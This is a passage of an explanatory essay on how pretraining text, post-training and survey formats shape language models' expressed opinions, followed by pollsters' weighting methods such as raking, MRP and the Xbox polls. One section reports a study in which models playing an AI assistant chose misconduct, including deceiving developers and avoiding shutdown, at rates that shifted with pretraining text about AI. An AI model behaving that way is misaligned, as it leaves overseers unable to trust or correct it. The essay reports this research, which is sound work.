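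They then searched five public corpora for documents that contained each case's keywords, including the names of the parties. In Dolma, an earlier version of the corpus behind OLMo 3, they collected between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and they used the average rating as the corpus's opinion. On 60 documents, the model's ratings correlated at 0.68 with those of a human annotator.

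The two OLMo models were the only ones in the study whose exact corpus, Dolma, the researchers could search. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, so differences in Dolma's text account for roughly a third to two fifths of the variation in their answers across cases. Both OLMo models and GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other corpora significantly more closely than they matched the survey's respondents.

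Other models fitted the pattern less well. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats in the survey, but the difference between the two was not reliable. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, which was trained on text in many languages, didn't correlate significantly with the three corpora that most of the others matched.

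Models tracked the corpora better than they tracked people partly because web text on these cases can be far from public opinion. Americans split almost evenly over the Court's decision on whether the college sports association could limit athletes' pay, but the documents from Dolma averaged 1.46, close to the bottom of the scale. The corpora also resemble one another more than any of them resembles the respondents, so a model that learned from almost any large web crawl would seem to follow all of them. GPT-4o seemed to, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training data.

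This evidence avoids one weakness of the eight-issue study. If the OLMo models matched Dolma only because both lean left, they should also have matched the survey's Democrats, but that match was not statistically significant. However, a language model rated the documents, and language models may share biases that bring its ratings closer to other models' answers. Sixty human ratings are too few to rule this out.

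### Changing the training text

Experiments that change the training text can show whether it affects a model's opinions. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. They tested the resulting models with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10.

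Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and training on right-leaning text moved them right. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by 1.60 points on average after Reddit text and 0.64 after news. Training on more text, or repeating the same text more times, did not push the model to the extremes. The original pretraining apparently still had a large influence on its scores.

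In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of BERT, a small language model, each on a week of coronavirus news from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio). Each copy then filled in blanks in survey statements, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The copies' scores correlated at 0.46 with the answers of people who relied on the same outlet, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. The fit was better where more people followed the news very closely.

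This shows that a modest amount of text from one source can move a model towards the opinions of the people who read or watch that source, even though most of them wrote none of the text. It doesn't show that the news changed anyone's mind, because outlets may choose an angle that suits their audience.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of government-controlled news. The researchers first searched CulturaX, a corpus made largely from Common Crawl, for Chinese documents that shared long passages with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites,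 so other sites had copied most of the text. Counting only pages from those known sites would therefore miss most of the state's share of the corpus.

Waight and colleagues then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of ordinary web text. Each version went through the same standard English post-training. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably than the original model in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China was not an autocracy, while the one trained on ordinary web text answered that it was.

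The comparison with other state news is the most informative part of the experiment because it holds subject and date constant and changes mainly who controlled the wording. The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese and other languages that share characters with Chinese. In the mixture formula, a question in Chinese gives more weight to text by people who write in Chinese, because the question is much more typical of them.

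Commercial models show the same pattern. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, they found the answer to the Chinese version of a question more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. In an audit of 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. These audits can't isolate the training data as the cause, and Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their own experiment resembles commercial training.

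### A small share of tokens can matter

All three training experiments trained a finished model on additional text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the text about AI. Their tests measured how a model acts when it plays an AI assistant, not its opinions on public issues. In each question, the model chose between acceptable conduct and misconduct, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown.

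| Pretraining text | Misconduct on questions matched by the added text | Misconduct on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1 percent of the tokens, so they could hardly have cut misconduct from 45 percent to 9 if the model had averaged over its whole corpus. But the researchers had written thousands of documents for each situation in the first set of questions, so the additions probably made up a large part of the text relevant to those questions. The group shares in the mixture formula also depend on the prompt. On a subject that few people write about, a small organised group could supply most of the relevant text without noticeably changing the corpus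 as a whole.

The formula doesn't fully explain these results. Adding bad examples had little effect, and good examples also helped on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The models evidently learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

### How much post-training changes

Post-training did not erase these differences in the experiment on AI conduct. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose misconduct 34 percent of the time, and the one with added good examples did so 9 percent of the time. However, the model with added bad examples now behaved better than the ordinary one, so the models' order after pretraining did not reliably predict their order after post-training.

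Pretraining can also influence the reward models developers use to correct a model. A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score another model's replies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Llama by the same developer with the same preference data favoured "Freedom".

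More generally, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying pretrained models showed the same difference, and it proved hard to remove when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. They didn't trace the difference to particular text, and Llama and Gemma differ in many ways besides their corpora.

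*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models already distinguish five kinds of moral concern after pretraining, and that post-training strengthens or weakens these distinctions but does not create them. This is evidence more about what models can represent than about which opinions they express, because a model can tell loyalty from fairness without favouring either.

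The opinions a model expresses can change quickly during post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used 550 questions on 11 topics to track these changes in four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They trained the models on example answers from either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat, mostly in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer barely changed, and the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15 points.

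The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of better and worse replies, usually changed their opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two replies in a standard pair tend to take the same stance, so the model learns little about which stance to prefer. When the researchers built pairs whose replies took different stances, this stage could change opinions too. The example answers from the earlier stage can override much of what a base model would say to a plain question, and they may come from another model. The researchers think training on WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be neutral or evasive.

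OLMo 3, the one model whose data Ceron and colleagues could examine at every stage, changed less. Its stances kept the same direction after post-training and mostly became stronger. But its post-training data leaned the same way as its pretraining data, so this doesn't show which stage matters more. Comparing finished models doesn't show it either. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a model's region of origin affects its training text, languages and moderation rules all at once.

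The experiments suggest that pretraining largely determines which opinions a model can associate with which kinds of people and wording, and that a comparatively small set of example answers can change which opinions it gives by default. If so, a developer could hide an imbalance in the corpus by training the model to answer neutrally, but the imbalance might reappear when a user's wording or language leads the model to draw on one group's text.

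A direct test would pretrain several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how much text each group supplies, then ask each model the same poll questions before and after identical post-training. None of these experiments did that. Each model in the AI-conduct study took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so a well-funded laboratory could run a test of that size.

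## How closely model answers match polls

Without such a test, researchers have to work backwards from finished models. They give a model a poll question and compare its opinion distribution with the distribution of people's answers. This shows how much the model's answers differ from those of a stated population, but not why.

### Measuring the distance

In most studies, researchers show the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and no other context. The model gives each letter a probability of coming next, and the researchers rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a developer doesn't release probabilities, the researchers ask the question many times and count the answers. They apply the pollster's weights to the human answers.

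Many poll questions have options in a natural order, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all". For these, researchers often use the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 10 percent of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. For ordered options the distance is

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

where F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, and G(k) is the same share for the model. Suppose a poll asks how much people trust the courts:

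| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| A fair amount | 40% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Not much | 20% | 40% | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| Not at all | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 60 points, so the distance W is 0.6, meaning the model's answers would have to move by 0.6 of an option on average to match people's. With four options, W can't exceed 3. Dividing 0.6 by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score of 0.8.

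That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that ignored the question and gave every option 25 percent would score 0.87 here, and one that always answered "a fair amount" would score 0.77. A score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of such programs, or with the scores that groups of people get when measured against one another.

### American groups

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of its kind to use this score. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. The study compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 groups within it.

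None of the models matched the public well. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The scores below are for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model from OpenAI trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
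| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models were closest to people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table. It leaned liberal because its score fell less for liberals (0.05) than for the very conservative (0.11). AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so human feedback doesn't always have this effect.

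All nine models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. Santurkar and colleagues point out that almost none of the workers who helped train InstructGPT were over 65. But the base models were trained without help from such workers and still matched older people poorly, so who the workers were can't be the whole explanation.

The lean also varied by subject, and even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on religion.

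*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeats the test on a newer model, GPT-4.1, which scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans on 1,506 questions from the same Pew panel. Both figures fall within the range of text-davinci-003's scores, so neither the lean nor the distance had changed much by this measure.

The gap between base and post-trained models has also persisted. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent base models and their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew poll. When the models played survey respondents, the base models' answers were off by 0.42 to 0.46 of an option on average, and the post-trained models' by 0.57 to 0.70. An equal split across the four options would have been off by 0.58.

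### Countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions in two international surveys, Pew's Global Attitudes polls and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M:

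JSD = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)).

Here p, q and m are the shares of an option in P, Q and M, and each sum runs over the options. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. For the question about the courts, it is 0.28. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" would be as far from the country's distribution as one that always answered "not at all".

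The single Anthropic model in the study gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but its answers could also be far from all of theirs. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

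*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey question with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations.

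GPT's resemblance to a country also rose with the share of people there who use the internet, at a correlation of 0.69, as coverage error would produce. But the correlation was 0.85 with both income per person and the United Nations' index of human development. Rich, educated and connected countries are largely the same countries, so these figures can't show that internet access is the cause. GPT also resembled Uruguay, a country of about 3.5 million people who can't have written much of the corpus. A model can therefore resemble a population simply because that population thinks like the people who did write it.

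Later tests mostly confirm the Western lean. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) uses ten survey questions to place models on a standard map of national values. All ten models that answered enough questions, including Chinese ones, landed on the self-expression half of the map, where Western countries cluster. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compares eight models with six countries and finds that five of the models, including GPT-5, are closest to the United States. The models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were further from China than from any of the other five. However, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 matched Iran well, which would be hard to explain by the amount of Iranian text in their training data.

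The evidence on language is less consistent. Durmus and colleagues found that their model still answered more like Americans than Russians when asked in Russian. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Translating the questions moved one model slightly closer to speakers of the language and the other three slightly further away. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgments varied by language but did not reproduce the differences between nations. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that language can steer models significantly towards a country's opinions. Averages over many topics may hide larger effects on a few, such as China's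 leaders, discussed in the previous section.

The surveys aren't neutral either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that its choice of questions reflects Western assumptions.

### The order and wording of the options

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argued that many of these matches come from the format of the test. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. All the models favoured the option labelled "A", and many of the smaller ones chose it almost every time.

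The researchers then asked each question with its options in every order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the answers. The base models now gave nearly equal probability to every option, even when asked whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, a question to which most people answer no. The post-trained models varied more, but all remained closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the American public, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

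A model that answers nearly at random will seem to best represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If the model splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, a group that splits 55–45 gets a similarity score of 0.95 and a group that splits 80–20 gets 0.70, whichever side each group favours. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The groups that base models had matched best, such as moderates and people with low incomes, were those with the most evenly spread answers. People over 65 had the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people had the least evenly spread answers of any marital group. The low scores of these two groups are therefore weak evidence that they are missing from the corpus.

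Santurkar and colleagues had changed the order of the options and reported that their results held. This does not answer the objection, because the near-random answers appear after averaging out the effect of order.

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer a better answer, since their models never saw the options. A base model continued an interview between a pollster and a participant, and another model assigned each free reply to one of the poll's categories. The base models matched people's answers more closely than an equal split across the options did in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by a measure that ignores the order of the options. The base models also reproduced which pairs of groups disagree most, something random answers could not do. Across 15 pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Protestants, the differences between the models' answers correlated at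 0.61 to 0.75 with the differences between people's. However, the questions were all about economics, where Americans divide sharply by party, and the model that sorted the replies agreed only moderately with a human expert.

A model can also give a different opinion when restricted to fixed options than when it answers freely, and its forced-choice answers can change with small edits to the prompt (Röttger and colleagues, 2024, cited in *Calibrated to Whom?*, 2026). In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) found that results also depend on whether the model reasons before answering and whether researchers take its most probable answer or sample many. These choices can make a model look more or less like people. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers per question.

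Tone also affects the answers. When Nguyen and Ahmad rewrote their instructions in a friendly and a combative style, one model moved 2.4 units on the map of values, about the distance between some countries. They also found that in 49 of 117 cases, a single model's answers varied more across wordings and repeated runs than different models' answers varied from each other. This makes rankings of which model is the most Western mostly unreliable, but the Western lean itself still holds because nearly all the models share it.

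### Right percentages, wrong people

A model can match a poll's overall results on every question and still not resemble the people who answered it. Suppose half of a town's residents support higher taxes and half support more immigration. The same people might hold both views, or the two views might be unrelated, but the poll would show 50 percent support for each either way.

This matters most for *persona prompting*, in which researchers describe a person to the model (say, a Protestant woman in her thirties) and ask it to answer as that person would. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) traces this kind of simulation to a company that pooled polls for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, sorted American voters into 480 types and simulated how each would react to a change of policy.

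Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole respondents by treating each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measuring the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the same percentile for distances between real people. The result, the *respondent coverage gap*, is about 1 if the simulated people match the real ones as well as a second human sample would. Higher values mean that some real respondents have no close simulated match.

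| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey (US) | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A statistical model of how answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real percentages | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, adjusted to the real percentages | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

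The language models did worse than a procedure that creates artificial respondents by drawing every answer independently. The comparison favours the statistical methods, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they tested them on. But adjusting the language models' answers to match the real percentages on each question closed only part of the gap. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 generally did better, as did models that were given all of their earlier answers. Even so, no language model did as well as the statistical model of how answers go together. Some language models produced only typical people, while others produced combinations of answers that were not close to any real respondent's.

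*Answering the persona, not the person*, a 2026 study by Suchecki and Florès, suggests why. They built a persona from each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 questions with that same person's. The persona's traits explained 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers. In the models' answers, those traits produced variation equal to 62 percent of all human variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini. The models gave answers close to the typical one for the persona, and these correlated at less than 0.3 with the actual person's answers. Repeated runs with the same persona varied only 12 percent as much as people who share that persona.

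Post-training probably contributes to this. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their true size. Exaggerated differences are easy to mistake for good knowledge of the groups. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent, but only about 31 percent of Russians had chosen that answer.

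### Predicting an opinion and expressing it

A model can predict a group's answers without giving those answers as its own. Wedgwood and colleagues tested the two separately by changing only how the prompt mentioned a country. They told the model that its user came from the country, asked it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. For GPT-5.4, these prompts reduced the distance between the model's answers and the country's real answers by 0.007, 0.031 and 0.073 respectively, from a starting distance of about 0.34. The prediction prompt also worked best for two of the other three models, while the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did about equally well with all three prompts.

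Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar split when they asked models to state the percentages directly. Post-trained models were generally better at this than their base versions, but they were worse at playing respondents. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average error of 0.27 of an option. A developer can therefore get a fairly good description of public opinion from a model whose own answers are far from the public's.

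In ordinary conversation, a model can decline to take sides. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports scripted conversations about abortion with Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. With users who presented themselves as strongly liberal, Grok 3 took a position in 4 percent of its first replies, 8 percent of its second and 56 percent of its third. A single poll question that requires an answer would miss this pattern. Grok 4.3 took a position in 34 percent of first replies, so how often a model takes a position can change between releases.

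Models can express opinions even when users ask only for help with writing. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares six models on issues in Sweden's 2026 election, scoring support for a proposal as positive and opposition as negative. On allowing the deportation of people with dual citizenship, Grok scored 1.55 and the other five averaged 0.68. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged 0.83. If the companies' web text is as similar from one company to another as the public corpora are, most of this difference probably arose after pretraining, but none of the six companies has published enough for anyone to check.

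### From the answers back to the corpus

The distance between a model's poll answers and a population's opinions is the sum of several steps:

answers − population = (corpus − population) + (base model − corpus) + (assistant − base model) + (poll answers − assistant's usual answers).

Only the first step, from population to corpus, concerns the corpus as a sample, and it combines the effects of who wrote the text, what the crawler reached and what the filters kept. Errors from different steps can also cancel out. Suppose 50 percent of a population supports a policy, but 62 percent of the relevant text does. The base model expresses support 60 percent of the time, the finished assistant does so 54 percent of the time in ordinary use, and the poll format lowers that to 51 percent. The assistant then looks almost perfectly representative, even though the corpus is 12 points off.

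Post-training can also enlarge an imbalance in the training answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on OpinionQA questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. With all five training methods, the models' answers to those questions leaned further towards the larger group than the training answers did. The size of the effect depended more on the method than on the model or the groups. So no one could work out the mix of training answers from the size of a lean alone, even if they knew that post-training was its only source.

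Base models tested with open questions come closest to isolating the effect of the corpus, because they have had no post-training. Their answers to the economic poll were much closer to the public's than those of their post-trained versions, so a good part of an assistant's distance from the public can arise after pretraining. The remaining gap between base models and the public still includes the effects of imperfect learning, the interview format and the passage of time, since Pew ran the poll in 2019 and the models learned from text written up to 2025.

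The Western lean is the pattern most likely to come from the corpus, because it appears in models from American, European and Chinese developers who train their assistants differently. That suggests a common cause, and the web text they share is an obvious candidate. But the lean could also spread between models, because many developers train new models on older models' outputs. Liu and colleagues found that this passes on a model's opinions even when the outputs contain no questions about opinion.

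## How pollsters correct self-selected samples

Pollsters almost never get a sample that matches the population they want to describe, so they adjust the answers before publishing an estimate. The adjustment always relies on outside information about the population because, as Wu (2022) points out in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, nobody can correct a self-selected sample from the sample alone.

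### Post-stratification

In *post-stratification*, the pollster divides the population into groups, finds the average opinion of each group's members in the sample, and combines these averages according to the groups' true sizes:

estimate = Σ Nⱼ ȳⱼ / Σ Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is the number of people in group j in the population and ȳⱼ is the average among those in the sample.

Suppose graduates are 40 percent of a country's adults but 80 percent of a sample of people who wrote about a policy online. In the sample, 70 percent of graduates and 40 percent of nongraduates support the policy. Unadjusted support is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 percent. Post-stratification uses each group's share of the adult population instead, which gives 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40, or 52 percent. Weighting individuals gives the same result if each graduate counts as half a person (0.4/0.8) and each nongraduate as three (0.6/0.2).

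The estimate now depends heavily on 200 people, so it is less precise. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how many equally weighted respondents would give the same precision:

n(eff) = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 2,000, so the 1,000 writers have an effective sample size of 500. Kish's formula is another way of writing the approximation applied earlier to Twitter users. It covers only random error, so it gives the true effective sample size only if the weights have removed all the bias.

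### Raking and propensity weighting

To post-stratify on several traits at once, a pollster must know how many people in the population have each combination of them, such as male graduates under 30 in the north. Often the pollster knows only the total for each trait, which is enough for *raking*. This method weights the sample to match the population totals for one trait at a time, and repeats until all the traits match. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes raking as the standard method at Pew and many other pollsters.

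Suppose a sample of 100 people contains 50 male graduates, 20 other men, 20 female graduates and 10 other women, while the population is half male and 40 percent graduates. The pollster first multiplies the men's weights by 50/70 and the women's by 50/30. Men and women now each make up half of the weighted sample, but graduates make up 69 percent. Multiplying the graduates' weights by 40/69 and everyone else's by 60/31 corrects education but lowers the men's share to 48.4 percent. The pollster then adjusts for sex again, then for education, and each round brings both traits closer to their population shares.

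In *propensity weighting*, the pollster instead estimates each person's chance of being in the sample and gives more weight to people whose chance was low. For an opt-in sample, the pollster estimates these chances by comparing its members with those of a *reference survey*, usually a probability sample that recorded the same traits. The reference survey doesn't need to include the opinion question.

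Mercer and colleagues combined opt-in respondents with records representing the whole population and trained a program to tell the two apart. If a person's traits suggested an 80 percent chance of coming from the opt-in sample and a 20 percent chance of coming from the population, that person's weight was 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. This method can use many traits and their combinations, but it may give a few unusual people very large weights. In a related method, *matching*, the pollster pairs each person in a reference sample with the most similar opt-in respondent and discards the unmatched respondents.

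### MRP and doubly robust estimation

Using more groups makes it more plausible that the respondents in each group are typical of it, but leaves fewer respondents per group. *Multilevel regression and post-stratification* (MRP) deals with this by using a statistical model to estimate opinion in every group, including groups with no respondents. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) used MRP in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* to analyze a poll of 345,858 people. They divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and previous vote into 176,256 groups, with an average of about two respondents each.

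Their model had roughly this form:

Pr(support) = logit⁻¹(baseline + sex + race + age + education + state + party + ideology + past vote).

Each term is a number that raises or lowers the predicted support, and logit⁻¹ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model estimates the term for people over 65 from everyone over 65 in the sample, and the term for Wyoming from everyone in the sample who lives there. It can therefore estimate the views of older women in Wyoming even if few of them answered. It also pulls terms based on little data towards zero, so a handful of people can't change a state's estimate much. The last step is ordinary post-stratification, using the model's estimates in place of the group averages.

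*Doubly robust* estimation combines predictions with propensity weights. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, gives the formula

estimate = (1/N) Σ [Ŷᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)].

The sum runs over all N people in the population. Ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for person i, Yᵢ is that person's real answer, Rᵢ is 1 if the person responded and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the estimated chance of responding. The formula starts with the predictions and adds a weighted average of the model's errors among those who responded.

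In the graduate example, suppose the model wrongly predicts 50 percent support in both groups but the weights are right. Support is 20 points above the prediction among graduates and 10 points below it among nongraduates, so the correction is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10, or 2 points, which raises the estimate to 52 percent. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the correction is zero on average and the estimate is again 52 percent.

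| Method | What the pollster needs from outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | The size of every group | Groups with few or no respondents |
| Raking | The population total for each trait | Unusual combinations of traits |
| Propensity weighting | A reference survey with individual records | Very large weights for a few people |
| MRP | The size of every group | A model that predicts opinion badly |
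| Doubly robust estimation | A reference survey, or everyone's traits | Weights and predictions that are both wrong |

### What all the methods assume

In their usual forms, these methods rely on the same four conditions. The first is *ignorable selection*, meaning that within each weighting group, the people in the sample hold the same opinions on average as the people left out. Second, everyone in the population must have had some chance of being included. Third, the pollster must know the population's makeup. Fourth, respondents must answer honestly about their opinions and the traits used for weighting.

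The first two conditions are the hardest to meet with web text. Suppose that in the graduate example, 90 percent of nongraduates never write online, and 25 percent of this group support the policy, compared with 40 percent of the nongraduates who do write online. Support among all nongraduates is then 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 40, or 26.5 percent, and support in the whole country is about 44 percent. The unadjusted estimate of 64 percent was therefore about 20 points too high, and the weighted estimate of 52 percent is still about 8 points too high.

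The weighted sample matches the population's education levels exactly, so nothing in it reveals the remaining error. Kish's formula still gives an effective sample size of 500, but with an error of 8 points, the sample is only about as accurate as a random sample of 35 people. A doubly robust estimate would also be 52 percent, because its predictions and its weights both rely on the nongraduates who write. Weighting on another trait could reduce the error only if that trait is related both to writing online and to views on the policy.

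Wu notes that pollsters can often find a reference survey, but that it may not measure the traits needed to make selection ignorable. The theory Wu reviews also assumes that one person's participation doesn't depend on anyone else's. People who post in reply to one another, or because a friend shared a link, violate this assumption, so a margin of error that relies on it may be too narrow.

### The Xbox polls

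The best-known success of these methods came from a very unrepresentative sample. Wang and colleagues polled users of the Xbox game console during the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign. Men were 93 percent of respondents but 47 percent of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65 percent of respondents but 19 percent of voters. Before adjustment, the answers suggested a landslide for the Republican, Mitt Romney.

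After MRP, the estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 points of Barack Obama's actual 52 percent share of the two-party vote. The average error across the states and Washington, D.C. was 2.5 points. The method even worked for women over 65, who are not typical Xbox players. It estimated their support for Obama at 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the exit poll, which interviews people as they leave polling stations.

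The adjustment used unusually good information. Respondents had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote, and an exit poll of 101,638 voters from that year supplied the size of each group. Most Democrats vote for the Democrat whether or not they own an Xbox, so the Democrats in the sample couldn't have voted very differently from other Democrats. Among the large groups for which Wang and colleagues give figures, the estimates for white Democrats and white Republicans were within about a point of the 2012 exit poll. The estimates overstated Obama's support by 7 points among white moderates and 5 points among white independents, whose votes are harder to predict from their traits.

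Adjusting for respondents' party also helped to explain changes over time. Obama's support seemed to fall sharply after the first televised debate. When Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party, they found that most of the movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered, rather than from changes in support.

### Reweighting the 1936 ballots

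The Literary Digest had information of this kind too, because its postcard asked people how they had voted in 1932. Of those who reported a vote, 50.7 percent said they had voted Republican, but Republicans won only about 40 percent of the actual vote. The statisticians Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick used this difference to reweight the poll. Chance and colleagues, who replicated their analysis, report weights of 0.782 for people who had voted Republican in 1932 and 1.197 for those who had voted Democratic.

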